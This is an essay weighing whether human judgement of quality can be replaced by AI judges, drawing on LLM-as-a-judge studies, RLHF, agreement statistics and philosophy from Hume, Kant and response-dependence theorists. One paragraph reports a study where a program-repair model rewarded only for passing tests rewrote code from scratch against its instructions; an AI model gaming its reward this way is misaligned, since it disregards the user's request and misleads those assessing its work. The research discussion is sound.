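# Is Human Judgement Irreplaceable in Defining Quality? What Would Settle Disputes Between People and AI

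## What people and AI disagree about when they disagree about quality

Judging quality means deciding how good something is, for example whether a story deserves publication, a design is ready to build, or a research proposal merits funding. Editors, examiners, critics and customers have always done this, and AI models now do it too. An AI judge is an AI model asked to score, rank or choose between pieces of work. Researchers often call this use of large language models (LLMs) "LLM-as-a-judge". AI judges' verdicts often differ from people's, and a common reply is that human judgement of quality is irreplaceable. That reply can mean several things, and evidence for one may have no bearing on the others.

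In 2026, a literary critic and ChatGPT disagreed about the quality of stories from a contest for AI-written fiction. The critic's first impression, given in *The 2026 Hyperstition Unslop AI fiction writing contest*, was that the stories were not slop (careless, mass-produced AI text) but were "not especially good" either. ChatGPT rated them very highly. The essayist Gwern, whom the critic quotes, had an opinion somewhere between the two and thought careful editing might make the best entries worth rereading.

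An invented case shows what may cause such a split. Suppose a magazine editor has room for one of two stories about a widow selling her house. She chooses the first, which breaks off before the sale goes through, because its voice is new to her and she was still thinking about the ending the next day. An AI judge picks the second. Its written explanation cites a clear structure, vivid description and a satisfying resolution, and adds that the widow's age in the first story changes from 71 to 74 within a single day.

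### Four senses of quality

The widow's age is a matter of correctness. Anyone can turn back the page and check it, and the editor loses nothing by conceding the point. Arithmetic, factual claims and computer programs with tests can be checked in the same way.

Fitness for a purpose is a separate part of quality, even in programming, where passing the tests can seem to be all that matters. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained models to repair faulty programs. When the only reward was for passing the tests, the model learned to rewrite the code from scratch, although it had been instructed not to. The repairs worked but were of little use to a programmer who wanted a small change to code she already understood. The researchers then added a second model, which learned to tell human repairs from machine ones, and rewarded the first model for repairs that both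 passed the tests and looked human. Accuracy rose from 50% to 65% and the edits stayed small. The editor's choice also has a purpose. If her issue already has three stories with tidy endings, she has a reason to want the untidy one, and an AI judge that sees only the two texts could not know that reason.

Quality can also mean value to an audience, which is what readers get from a work, such as pleasure, instruction, or a reason to finish it or recommend it. This value depends on who the readers are. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) asked 28 expert readers, all writers and nearly all with graduate training in creative writing, and 131 general readers without that training to choose between short passages and explain their choices. In one pair, an expert praised the second passage for its idiosyncratic voice, whose internet slang made the character believable.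 A general reader had to reread that passage, found it hard to follow and preferred the simpler language of the first. Across the study, general readers tended to reward flow and clarity, while experts wrote about narrative perspective, imagery and syntax. The invented AI judge's praise for clear structure is rather like the general readers' responses, so its dispute with the editor may be one that people were already having among themselves.

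The editor would probably say she means something else, artistic merit, and that the story is good as a piece of writing whether or not her subscribers enjoy it. The blogger philosophybear, who compared AI rankings of essays with readers' rankings, also distinguishes how readers rank a piece from its "true quality". Merit is the hardest of the four to determine. A reader can check the widow's age, and the magazine can see how well the finished issue fits together and survey subscribers to find out which story they liked. There is no agreed procedure like these for merit, and some philosophers hold that merit itself is a disposition to produce certain responses in suitable people, a view known as response-dependence.

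### Three claims in one sentence

"Human judgement is irreplaceable" runs together three claims.

1. The constitution claim: human responses make a thing good, so that without them there would be no fact about its quality.

2. The detection claim: only humans can reliably tell which things are good.

3. The authority claim: humans should have the last word on quality, whoever detects it better.

Each claim can be true while the other two are false. The constitution claim is at its most plausible for jokes, because a joke is funny because people laugh at it, or would if they heard it. Yet a model trained on recordings of thousands of comedy shows might predict the laughs better than any comedian, and a comedian who let it choose the running order wouldn't wrong anyone.

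For welds, the detection claim can be true on its own. Whether a weld will hold depends on the metal, not on anyone's reaction to it. Even if only experienced human inspectors can tell a sound weld from a weak one without breaking it, they are wrong if a weld they passed snaps in a load test.

The example of a flood barrier can isolate the authority claim. Whether the barrier holds is again a matter of physics. Suppose a model predicts failures better than any engineer. The town may still insist that an official it can vote out decides whether the design is good enough, because the residents will bear the loss if the barrier fails and want someone to answer for it.

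The constitution claim does not establish the detection claim. Even if human laughter makes jokes funny, any one person can be poor at predicting whether an audience will laugh. The authority claim also needs its own argument, because an experiment on who detects quality better cannot by itself establish who ought to decide. The detection claim is the one that experiments can address most directly.

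### The 2026 debate about taste

People in the technology industry have been having this argument under the name "taste". In February 2026 Paul Graham, co-founder of the start-up investor Y Combinator, predicted that taste would matter more in the AI age, because when the tools let everybody produce whatever they like, people will stand out by what they decide to produce. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, followed with "Taste is a new core skill", and Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was also looking for taste in people he hired. The economic reasoning is that as production gets easier, there is more work to choose from, and the ability to choose among it becomes the scarce resource.

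That could be true without benefiting people, because picking might also become easy. So the argument also needs the detection claim, which the replies attacked. *Is taste a 'new core skill'?* (2026) records two early replies. Nan Yu, head of product at the software company Linear, told readers that "you probably don't have better taste than AI", and the writer Matt Shumer argued that an AI can learn whatever it can train on.

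*Why We Like Things* (Nguyen, 2026) reports a more specific objection from the literary scholar Leif Weatherby, that language models already contain judgements of taste because their training material includes literary criticism and people's ratings of models' answers. Weatherby attributes the talk of taste as a last human preserve to anxiety among industry leaders whose own products are making their skills less valuable. He is right about the training material, but containing criticism does not guarantee good judgement, and only tests can show whether a model can use what it has absorbed to judge a new work well. Nguyen also notes that British politicians set up public design schools in the 1830s because they worried that French goods were better designed than those from British factories, and they assumed that people could learn taste.

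In *"Taste" Will Not Save You*, Su (2026) expects people to stop talking about taste, as Su thinks they have stopped talking about "prompt engineering". Commentators had recently called that skill, wording requests to AI models, the profession of the future. Su's case rests partly on how people use the word "taste". Some use it for whatever AI cannot do yet, so it covers less with every new model, and others use it for an essence that machines lack by definition. On either use, no evidence could count against the human advantage. If taste means knowing what the public will love, Su grants that a few people have it, including Steve Jobs, but holds that most do not, or at least have no more of it than AI does. Su therefore denies the detection claim for nearly everyone, but supports this with anecdotes about product managers and hit toys and gives no measured comparison between people and models.

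When Anthropic described its Opus 4.7 model as more "tasteful", a spokesperson told Axios for *AI's taste test* (2026) that the company meant closer to "what an experienced practitioner in that domain would consider great work". This definition uses expert judgement as the standard but leaves open whether the expert is right. In the same report, the investor Marc Andreessen denies that AI has taste, by which he means that it cannot yet pick the best companies to invest in. His claim is about detecting quality, and returns on investment could test it.

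Hardly anyone in this debate defends the constitution claim. The artist Moussa comes closest in *LLMs don't have Taste Buds* (2026), which ties taste to culture and shared human values. Moussa also describes a personal sense of taste that is based on noticing what brings joy and is hard to put into words.

### How human preferences get into a model, and how a model judges

The ratings in Weatherby's argument enter a model largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the usual version, raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a score r. They fit the scores so that the probability of a rater choosing answer A over answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). If the scores are equal, each answer has an even chance of being chosen, and if A's score is higher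 by 1, raters should choose A about 73% of the time. The developers then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The trained model therefore tends to favour what those raters tended to prefer, including any bad habits they shared.

An AI judge can be an ordinary language model with a suitable prompt. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes three common formats. The judge can score a piece of work on a scale such as 1 to 10, choose the better of two pieces, or score a piece against a reference answer. A reference answer helps with factual questions that the model might get wrong on its own. Many prompts also include a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. The prompt in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) supplies an instruction, a response and a rubric, then asks for detailed feedback based strictly on the rubric, followed by a whole-number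 score from 0 to 4. Because a model's output can vary from run to run, the researchers collected 30 evaluations of every response from each of two models.

*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) measured an AI judge's preference between two stories, labelled A and B, by the probability the model assigned to each choice, so the judge did not have to write anything. Before measuring a judge's taste, the study tested it on 180 pairs that set an intact story against one of three bad alternatives: the same words in random order, the first sentence alone, or a story written for a different prompt. To pass, a judge had to prefer the intact story in at least 80% of the shuffled pairs, with a margin of error that stayed above 50%. Other studies could copy this check, because a model that cannot pass it still produces probabilities, but they are meaningless.

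Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, asked OpenAI's GPT models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, to rate the literary quality of short texts out of 10. He started with three plain sentences about a man walking in the rain and added increasingly extravagant vocabulary. According to The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026), the models gave high marks to near-nonsense such as "Goetterdaemmerung's corpus haemorrhaged through cryptographic hash", even with their reasoning features switched on. Henry Shevlin of the University of Cambridge, who took no part in the work, called this a way to short-circuit a model's judgement but doubted that people are very different. The test shows a fault in the models, but it doesn't show that people would have done better, because no human readers rated the same sentences.

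### Blind comparison and kappa

Readers who know that a machine wrote a text may mark it down for that reason, so in a blind comparison people choose between two works without knowing who or what made them. In Chakrabarty and Dhillon's study, a typical example, human writers and AI models each wrote a passage of 200 to 450 words with the same content, in the style of the same well-known author. Three expert readers and five general readers judged each pair, the majority decided, and no writer judged their own work. The researchers left the famous authors' originals out of the quality test because a judge might have recognised them.

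Many raters can disagree with a majority verdict, so studies also report how much raters agree. The raw percentage overstates agreement, because two people choosing by coin toss would agree on about half of all pairs. Kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then dividing the result by the maximum possible agreement above chance. If two raters agree on 70 of 100 pairs and would agree on 50 by chance, kappa is (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40. A kappa of 0 means agreement at chance level, and 1 means full agreement.

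How often two raters agree by chance depends on their habits. If both pick the first story 90% of the time whatever it contains, they will agree by chance on 82 pairs in 100 (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). An observed agreement of 82% then gives a kappa of 0.

On writing quality, Chakrabarty and Dhillon's expert readers reached kappas between 0.41 and 0.67, and their general readers only 0.07 to 0.22. The low figures might reflect careless reading or real differences in taste, and we can't tell which from kappa alone. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) compared AI models' choices between pairs of AI safety research proposals with those of experienced researchers. Agreement among humans was put at 77%, and Anthropic's Fable 5 model scored 60%. If chance agreement is 50%, correcting for it gives kappas of 0.54 and 0.20.

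Kappa measures only agreement. Two editors who both dislike present-tense stories will often agree and get a high kappa, even if the stories they reject are good.

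## Does quality depend on human responses?

If human responses make a story good, as the constitution claim holds, it is hard to see how anyone's response could be mistaken. Yet editors sometimes reread a story and decide their first judgement was wrong. In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), David Hume tried to explain how taste can be based on feeling and still be mistaken, and philosophers still argue about his answer.

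### Hume's true judges

Hume starts with a view he wants to limit, that the beauty of things "exists merely in the mind which contemplates them". On this view, a belief refers to something outside itself, so only one of a thousand different opinions on a subject can be true. But because a feeling refers to nothing beyond itself, a thousand readers can feel differently about one poem without any of them being in error. Disputing beauty is therefore as pointless as disputing whether a dish is really sweet.

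Hume agrees that beauty is a matter of feeling, but he doesn't agree that all verdicts are equal. Anyone who ranked John Ogilby, a minor poet and translator, with Milton would seem to him as absurd as someone who thought a molehill as high as Tenerife. People talk about the equality of tastes when two works are close, and forget it when they are far apart. (Hume puts John Bunyan as far below the essayist Joseph Addison, which few readers would do now, so an obvious verdict can date.)

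Hume argues that certain qualities please people because of how human minds are built. When those qualities fail to please somebody, he thinks something is wrong with the person or the circumstances, just as a man with a fever can't judge flavours. He borrows a story from *Don Quixote* in which two men taste wine from a barrel. One calls it good apart from a hint of leather, the other good apart from a hint of iron, and the company laughs at both. Then somebody empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather thong. The men were reporting sensations, but those sensations were caused by something in the wine.

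A true judge, for Hume, has five marks:

- delicacy, which is the ability to notice small or mixed qualities, as the wine tasters did, and to feel their effect;
- practice in the particular art, including more than one reading of the work;
- comparison with other works, since a person who has seen only crude paintings will admire them;
- freedom from prejudice, including friendship or enmity with the author;
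- good sense, which a judge needs in order to follow how the parts fit together and what the work is for.

Hume calls the joint verdict of such people "the true standard of taste and beauty", and he thinks they are rare. Whether an AI model could be one of them depends partly on whether delicacy requires feeling.

He also accepts that no standard can settle differences that come from temperament or a country's customs. A reader may love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty without being mistaken at any age. *The Chief Business of the True Judges in Hume's Standard of Taste* (2024) argues that the joint verdict sets the standard because it includes these blameless differences, not because the judges converge. On that reading, if good judges split over the two stories about the widow and her house, the split may be the correct verdict, and a single score from an AI judge would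 leave out their disagreement.

### Is the standard circular?

The usual complaint is that Hume's account is circular because it uses good art to identify true judges and true judges to identify good art. *Not Circular* (Windsor, 2023) takes the standard version of this objection from the philosopher Peter Kivy. In that version, good works are those that good critics approve, good critics are those with the five marks, and critics with the five marks are the ones who approve good works. A developer could reason in the same circle by hiring raters who like the stories it already considers good, then citing their ratings as evidence that those stories are good.

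Kivy thought that most of the circle could be broken. We do not need to know which paintings are good to check whether a critic reasons well or favours her friends. To check for delicacy, he suggested looking at emotional sensitivity in general, since people who feel strongly about life probably feel strongly about art. Windsor rejects that step because Hume recommended cultivating taste as a comfort for people whose feelings about life are too strong, which suggests that such people do not already have taste.

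Jeffrey Wieand replied that the circle affects only our ability to find the judges, whose verdicts might still settle what is beautiful even if nobody could identify them. This reply saves the standard but makes it useless, and Windsor adds that it leaves us no reason to believe a standard exists. James Noxon accepted the circle as an accurate account of how reputations grow. Works survive because connoisseurs look after them, and connoisseurs make their names by appreciating those works. But this doesn't show that some tastes are better than others, which is what Hume was trying to show.

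Windsor's own solution starts with works that have pleased people in many countries over many centuries. People can identify such works, Homer's among them, without first knowing who the good critics are. They can then draw general rules from these works and use the rules to test a critic. Windsor imagines two visitors to the National Gallery in London disagreeing over two Caravaggios. One points out that a disciple's far hand in *The Supper at Emmaus* is too large. If the other visitor accepts the rule about proportion for paintings of that kind, and hadn't noticed the error, she has some reason to trust his eye over hers, and more reason if this keeps happening.

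This breaks the circle if survival is a good sign of merit. Caravaggio is an awkward example, because he was out of favour from the mid-seventeenth century until the early twentieth, when, on the usual account, a critic revived his reputation. Windsor also doubts that the five marks suit every art, since some dance music may be best appreciated drunk. He suggests that there are several "worlds" of shared taste, each with its own good judges.

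The test of time also can't settle the editor's dispute with an AI, because the story on her desk was written last month. She could instead test the AI on old works, but it was trained on centuries of praise for Homer, so its own praise for him proves very little about its judgement.

### Response-dependence as a formula

Philosophers have since turned Hume's idea into a general scheme:

x is good if and only if x is disposed to produce response R in subjects S under conditions C.

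The word "disposed" solves the problem of mistaken responses. A story in a drawer can be good even if nobody reads it, just as a vase is fragile even if nobody drops it. López de Sa (2006), in *The Case against Evaluative Realism*, points out that *The Simpsons* can be funny on days when it fails to amuse us. Something can therefore seem good without being good, or the reverse, although responses still determine what being good is.

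Without limits, however, the scheme fits any property, as Vallentyne (1995) shows in *Response-Dependence, Rigidification, and Objectivity*. A thing is square if and only if perfect detectors of squareness would perceive it as square, and nobody thinks this makes squareness depend on minds. One remedy he considers is to restrict S to beings that actually exist, or to human beings. So the constitution claim has little content until someone specifies S and C, and their choice changes what a disagreement with an AI judge means.

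Suppose S is the magazine's subscribers as they are, and C is an evening at home with the new issue. The better widow story is the one those subscribers would enjoy more. If an AI judge predicts their enjoyment better than the editor does, it is right and she is wrong, whatever her training. But the AI judge is wrong if the subscribers would enjoy the other story more. If the subscribers disagree with each other, as the expert and general readers did in Chakrabarty and Dhillon's experiment, there may be no answer to which story is better. Vallentyne notes that when members of S respond differently, some things will be neither good nor bad, which he thinks is tolerable as long as there aren't too many of them.

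If S is trained critics, the subscribers' enjoyment counts as evidence only where it matches the critics'. The invented AI judge rates tidy endings highly, which made it right when S was the subscribers but may make it wrong now. An AI judge could still win the argument by predicting the critics' responses better than the editor does, but the formula would no longer help anyone who suspected that the critics shared a bad habit.

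A third possibility keeps ordinary people as S but changes C, so that quality depends on how they would respond after rereading, hearing the arguments and learning what they had missed. Nobody may know yet what that response would be, so an AI judge could be right even when every living reader disagrees with it, if it has noticed something that would change their minds. The test would be to tell readers what it noticed and see whether they change their minds. C also has to specify whether readers know who wrote the story. If knowing the author is part of reading properly, a blind comparison measures the response under the wrong conditions.

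Finally, S could be any rational being. Human responses would then have no special standing, and a rational AI system's responses might count too, depending on R. If R is agreement after weighing reasons, an AI system could perhaps give it, but if R is pleasure, only something that feels pleasure can. Restricting S to humans would exclude AI systems, but it would make the constitution claim true by definition, so someone who doubted the claim would learn nothing from it.

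### If everyone came to love cliché

Suppose that by 2046 people have read so much AI prose that they all love clichés. A thriller full of pounding hearts and deafening silences gives them the pleasure readers used to get from a fresh phrase. Has the thriller become good?

Whether the thriller has become good depends on whether S can change. A description is rigid if it keeps picking out the same thing whatever else changes. If S is rigid, such as "readers as they actually are in 2026", the thriller has not become good. If S is flexible, such as "readers, whatever they are like at the time", it has.

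The flexible reading seems right for some qualities. López de Sa argues that if everybody's sense of humour changed completely, few of us would insist that *The Simpsons* was still funny and that the new audience was missing the joke. He thinks the same of "tasty", "comfortable" and "fashionable". He wants to extend the treatment to values in general, but admits his case rests on intuitions his opponents may not share.

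Vallentyne supports the opposite intuition with a moral example. If some change in the atmosphere made everyone approve of torture for fun, a flexible account would make torture for fun permissible. That seems crazy to us, and we would say that the people had become depraved. The intuition is weaker for cliché, because one can feel that the readers of 2046 have lost something without feeling that they are mistaken.

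Fixing S to present readers keeps the standard from drifting, but Vallentyne argues that it also turns the view into a form of objectivism. He compares it to how we identify water. We may identify it as the clear stuff in our rivers, but water is H2O, and it would still be H2O if something else flowed there. Similarly, we would use the pleasure of today's readers to identify certain features of prose, perhaps precision and surprise, and being good would simply be having those features. Prose that had them would be good even if no reader enjoyed it. Fixing S to protect human taste from AI therefore gives up most of the constitution claim.

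The choice of 2026 also needs a reason. If each generation fixes S to itself, a critic in 2026 who calls the thriller bad doesn't contradict a critic in 2046 who calls it good, because they are talking about different features.

Vallentyne mentions a compromise that lets S change but cleans up the subjects' responses, for instance by requiring them to be fully informed. Hume's demand for comparison is similar. Readers in 2046 who have read nothing but AI prose would love cliché the way someone who has seen only crude paintings admires them. But if they know Chekhov and Woolf well and still prefer cliché, the compromise implies that cliché has become good. Hume might have agreed, since he writes of supposed faults in the poet Ariosto, "If they are found to please, they cannot be faults".

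The choice affects whether an AI judge trained on ratings from 2026 should be retrained. If S is fixed, the judge stays accurate and retraining it on ratings from 2046 would make it worse, but if S can change, the judge goes out of date and needs the new ratings. Reading AI prose would have influenced those ratings, though, so a developer could make its stories better by changing the readers rather than the stories. That seems to me a serious drawback of the flexible view, at least for anything more important than jokes.

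### Realism, judge-dependence and good knives

A realist about aesthetic value would say that the readers of 2046 have lost the ability to recognise a value that is still there. López de Sa objects that a value should have some influence on people's motives, and a value to which everyone was indifferent would have none. McDowell replied that a realist needn't expect values to motivate people who can't recognise them.

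In *Aesthetic Antirealism*, Cooke (2003) rejects realism but explains its appeal. When we listen to a sonata, its grace seems to be in the music itself. We also ask each other for reasons and treat our verdicts as open to correction, which makes sense if those verdicts describe something independent of us. Cooke distinguishes two versions of realism. Robust realists think a work's merit doesn't depend on how anyone would respond to it in any circumstances. Modest realists think it doesn't depend on how anyone actually responds, but may depend on how people would respond in the right circumstances.

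Robust realism leaves the most room for AI judges, because it implies that everyone could be wrong about a poem. *Objective Aesthetic Values in Art* (McGorrigan, 2015) illustrates this independence from human opinion with the shape of the Earth, which was round even when people agreed that it was flat. But the Earth's roundness had other effects that people could discover. It is hard to say what could show everyone that they were wrong about a sonnet, except that some of them came to respond to it differently.

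Cooke's objection concerns what a work of art is. He takes an example from the philosopher Arthur Danto, who imagined a gallery of eight identical red canvases. One shows the Israelites crossing the Red Sea, another is called *Kierkegaard's Mood*, and the last is just a painted object that nobody has offered for interpretation. If interpretation makes the difference between these works, at least some of their qualities depend on minds. Cooke concludes that the best judgements determine what is true in aesthetics rather than report a truth that already existed.

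McGorrigan defends a view close to modest realism, on which a work has a certain aesthetic value if and only if a human critic in ideal circumstances would experience it as having that value. The critic detects the value rather than creating it, because the features responsible are in the work whether or not anyone notices them. But those features count as valuable only because the experiences they cause are worth having. This is very close to the formula with an idealised S. On this view, a machine could find the features, while human experience would remain the reason for caring about them.

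Kölbel (2020), in *The Judge-Dependence of Aesthetic and Moral Judgement*, instead gives up a shared S. On his account, a person is correct to call something beautiful if and only if she herself is disposed to respond to it with a certain kind of pleasure under favourable conditions. He prefers this to an ideal-critic account partly because of motivation. I have a reason to go and see a painting if it would delight me, but if it would delight an ideal critic, I have a reason only if I resemble the critic or want to.

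Kölbel considers three objections. The first is that some verdicts, such as that Florence is ugly, seem wrong no matter who gives them. He answers that a person with a strong aversion to terracotta and marble might be correct to call Florence ugly, and that we are really condemning that person's taste. The second is that some people seem to be experts. Kölbel thinks wine experts earn the title mainly by detecting and knowing about the features that cause our responses, which is an objective skill, while art critics earn it partly by having a taste that others want to share. The third is Immanuel Kant's observation that someone who calls a thing beautiful demands that everyone agree. Kölbel regards this as an exaggeration, since we expect agreement only from people whose taste we presume to be like ours.

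If Kölbel is right, the editor may be correct to call the first widow story beautiful even if another reader is correct to deny it, and the most useful thing an AI judge could do is learn what each reader is disposed to love. That suits a recommendation service better than a prize jury. Jurors cite passages and try to change each other's minds, and it is unclear what they are arguing about if each is right by her own standards. Kölbel replies that to assert something is to propose that the group accept it for the purposes of the conversation. This explains why the jury needs a decision, but not why a juror might think the decision was wrong. He is more hesitant about morality, where we find it odd to grant that someone else correctly calls an act good while refusing to call it good ourselves. The same oddness will arise when people and AI judges assess an answer to a moral question.

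The philosopher Peter Geach argued in 1956 that the standard for "good" depends on the noun it describes, whereas all of these views treat "good" as naming one property. "Big" also depends on its noun, so a big flea is not a big animal. "Red" is different, because one person could establish that a thing is red and another that it is a car. A good knife is good by the standards of knives. Once we know what knives are for, we can test one on a loaf of bread without considering anyone's feelings about it.

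Geach's point removes a large part of quality from the dispute, including the quality of welds, flood barriers and repairs to programs. People choose the purpose of these things, and the world then determines how well they serve it. An AI could be better than any person at judging how well they do so. It is harder to say what the standards for stories are. Hume also held that we should judge every work by its end. He thought eloquence should persuade, history should instruct, and poetry should please by way of the passions and the imagination. Persuading, instructing and pleasing are all effects on somebody, so judging these works by the standards of their kind still depends on an audience, and we have to decide which audience counts.

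### Taste as a historical product

Hume could leave S vague because he thought the principles of taste were nearly the same in everyone. Hullman, Holtzman and Gelman (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Aesthetic Judgment*, argue that the way we interpret art is "not an innate human faculty" but something that art history, criticism and museums built up to serve social purposes. Drawing on other scholars, they say the ancient Greeks did not separate works of art from other skilfully made objects, and sixteenth-century collectors put paintings on the same crowded shelves as skulls and scientific instruments. The modern museum, with its white space and single story of progress, came in the nineteenth century and taught visitors to read each work both as evidence of its time and as an expression of something timeless in humanity.

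Hullman and colleagues think that people now bring these habits to AI. Their main example is the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who read an explanation by GPT-4, written as if by him, of why he wrote his book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. He complained that it got his reasons wrong, which he was in a position to know, but also that it was vapid and lacked the authenticity of human speech. They think that in the second complaint he was, like the museum visitor, looking for a human essence and defining it by what the machine lacks. They also dispute the contrast between human creation and algorithms, since artists such as Rembrandt used apprentices and Mark Twain kept looking for a system to automate his writing. They expect aesthetic judgement to change with the technology, as they say it always has.

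The argument is a problem for anyone who wants to fix S to people as they are now. Nothing about the taste of 2026 is natural, and if readers came to love cliché, it would not be the first time taste had followed a change in how people make things. The argument is less of a problem for the constitution claim, which requires that quality depend on human responses but allows those responses to change. The history also doesn't show that nothing is stable. Even if the habit of reading museum labels is two centuries old, the pleasure people take in a well-told story could be much older. Finding out how much is stable would require comparing the responses of readers from different cultures and periods, which Hullman and colleagues don't do in their interpretation of European art history.

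### What colour shows about detection

As with jokes, human responses could make a thing good even if people are not the best at detecting its quality. Hume's comparison with colour suggests how an instrument might do better. He says we call an object's appearance in daylight, to a healthy eye, its true colour, even though colour is "merely a phantasm of the senses". On this view, a tomato is red because it would look red to people with normal sight in good light. Without perceivers like these, there would be light of various wavelengths but no red.

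A paint shop can nevertheless match colours with an instrument that shines light on a sample and measures how much the surface reflects at each wavelength. Software converts the readings into a colour using data on how human eyes respond, which researchers first gathered from a small group of observers in the 1920s. The instrument cannot see and depends on human vision for its calibration, but it still sorts paint more reliably than a colour-blind assistant or a normally sighted one working under a yellow lamp.

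The same holds for dispositions in general. Kölbel observes that we can infer that a vase is fragile from the fact that it is porcelain, without dropping it. He allows that people can learn about the features behind our aesthetic responses indirectly too, from general knowledge or measuring devices. If a model could find the features of a story that move readers, it could predict which stories would move them without being moved itself.

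Taste is harder to calibrate than colour. Kölbel argues that competent judges of colour must roughly agree in good conditions, or we would not use the word "red" as we do, whereas people can disagree about beauty without any of them being incompetent. Somebody therefore has to decide whose responses a story-judging instrument should predict, and measuring more stories can't settle that choice.

Unlike the paint shop's instrument, the editor can read the story and notice how it affects her. But that only tells her how one reader responded on one afternoon, and the formula is about how subjects S would respond under conditions C. Her reading may not meet those conditions if, for example, the story is her ninetieth manuscript of the week.

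## Can a judge that feels nothing tell good from bad?

However tired the editor was by her ninetieth manuscript, it still bored her, charmed her, or left her thinking about the ending the next day. Many people doubt that an AI judge can recognise good work, because they think no work affects it in this way. Whether AI systems feel anything is an open question. If they do, much of the case against them no longer applies, and the question becomes whether their feelings are enough like ours. If they feel nothing, the detection claim still needs an argument that a judge without feelings can't reliably tell good stories from bad ones.

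### Why people might have to judge for themselves

In *The Critique of Judgement* (1790), Kant describes a young poet who is convinced that his poem is beautiful, although the public and his friends disagree. He may go along with popular taste to win recognition, but he still thinks the poem is beautiful. He changes his mind only years later, when practice has sharpened his own judgement. Kant approves, because "taste lays claim simply to autonomy".

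Kant thinks other people's opinions can give us good reason to doubt our own. If a man sees a wood in the distance where everyone else sees a town, he has good reason to trust them over his own eyes. If a hundred people praise a poem he dislikes, he may likewise suspect that he hasn't read enough poetry. But neither their praise nor the rules of famous critics can show him that the poem is beautiful. Kant compares this to hearing that a dish contains only ingredients he likes. He still has to taste it, because a judgement of taste rests on pleasure and "I must feel the pleasure immediately".

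Kant's account leaves some room for an AI judge. He contrasts calling one particular tulip beautiful, which requires delight in that tulip, with the statement "All tulips are beautiful", which a person can reach by comparing many judgements. He considers the general statement a logical judgement rather than a judgement of taste, but he doesn't call it false. An AI judge's verdict on a story would be closer to the general statement, because the model has learned which features tend to go with human praise and has found them in the story. Kant would say that the model had not exercised taste. He also holds that no rule can prove an individual thing beautiful, but a judge can be right most of the time without proof.

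The modern version of Kant's demand is the acquaintance principle, which Richard Wollheim formulated in 1980. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Testimony* (2024), it requires anyone judging how good a work is to rely on "first-hand experience" of it. Wollheim added that one person can pass such a judgement to another only within very narrow limits. In Alison Hills's example, the editor of the film magazine *Sight and Sound* tells Evelyn that *Citizen Kane* is one of the greatest films ever made. It would be odd for Evelyn to become confident that the film is excellent just because he said so. It is also odd to announce that Picasso's *Guernica* is harrowing if you have never seen it, and adding "but I haven't seen it" sounds even odder. The principle still has defenders, including Sauchelli (2023), in *In Defence of the Acquaintance Principle in Aesthetics*.

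An editor who accepts an AI judge's verdict on a story she hasn't read is in Evelyn's position, because she is relying on another's word. The AI judge has the whole text, so the objection to it must be that processing a text without feeling anything is not the relevant kind of experience.

### Taking a critic's word

Philosophers who are pessimists about aesthetic testimony think we can't properly form aesthetic judgements on someone else's word, and optimists think we can. They mostly argue about bare verdicts, which are given without reasons. A score of 8 out of 10 from an AI judge is a bare verdict, whereas a newspaper film review also describes the film and explains what the critic liked.

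Optimists point to what people do. Nanay, in *Acquaintance Principle, imagination, and mental imagery*, asks why anyone would read film critics if nothing they wrote could justify an opinion of the film. People also spend money and evenings on films that critics have praised, which is hard to explain if praise is almost no evidence that a film is good. And most of us readily believe that a valley we have never visited is beautiful.

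Pessimists may answer that a judgement of beauty rests on pleasure, and hearing someone's verdict gives the listener no pleasure in the work. Hopkins (2000), in *Beauty and Testimony*, replies that we also judge colour by a response, the way a thing looks, yet I can learn from you that your car is red. A pessimist could insist that with beauty the response has to be one's own, but Hopkins says this only restates what needed explaining. Kant has a further difficulty, because he thinks that someone who finds a thing beautiful may demand everyone's agreement. If you are entitled to demand mine, it is strange that I'm not entitled to give it on your word. Hopkins still thinks Kant is largely right that we can't judge a thing beautiful on someone else's word, but he objects that Kant hasn't explained why.

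Malcolm Budd's reply, summarised in the lexicon entry *Acquaintance Principle*, distinguishes appreciating a quality from knowing that a work has it. A person has to see how a dance is graceful to appreciate its gracefulness, but she needs only a reliable informant to know that it is graceful. On this view, Evelyn can know that *Citizen Kane* is a great film before she sees it, although she can't yet appreciate it. I'll call the opinion that a work is good a verdict, to distinguish it from appreciation.

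The value of testimony then depends on whether the informant is reliable. Aaron Meskin, an optimist about testimony, thinks that people are often poor informants about art because snobbery makes them insincere or they lack the education to judge. Rebecca Wallbank thinks the problem is that listeners can't check whether an informant is reliable. If I like the films a critic likes, I learn that we have similar taste, but we may both have bad taste. AI judges have versions of both problems. The GPT models in Christoph Heilig's test rated extravagant near-nonsense highly, much as a snob might, though they had no social motive to do so. McGorrigan argues that testimony is evidence of aesthetic value, though weak and hard to accumulate. An AI judge should make it easier to accumulate, since it can assess thousands of stories in a day, but somebody still has to decide what to check its verdicts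 against.

Fileva (2023) concludes in *My Delicate Taste* that none of the main pessimist arguments defeats a plausible optimism, although she thinks optimists still need to explain why cases like Evelyn's seem odd. Even if she is right, that doesn't quite vindicate the AI judge. A human critic's recommendation of a film begins with her own response to it, just as a report that a car is red begins with somebody seeing the car. If the AI judge feels nothing and is the first to assess a new story, nobody has yet responded to that story, and the verdict depends on how people responded to others. Its defenders therefore have to show that responses to old works can be used to predict the response to a new one.

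### What a correct verdict leaves out

Some pessimists accept that a critic's verdict can give us knowledge but think we shouldn't use it. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues that when we engage with art, we value forming judgements more than getting them right. He compares someone who defers to a critic to a marathon runner who takes a taxi to the finish line. Others compare deference to giving a child a calculator, which supplies the answer but stops the child from learning to work it out.

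These objections would apply even to an AI judge that was never wrong, so they can't support the detection claim. How much they matter depends on why someone wants the verdict. A reader who lets a model decide what she thinks of a novel has missed much of the point of reading it. The objections matter less for the magazine editor, who is choosing on behalf of subscribers who will read the story and judge it themselves.

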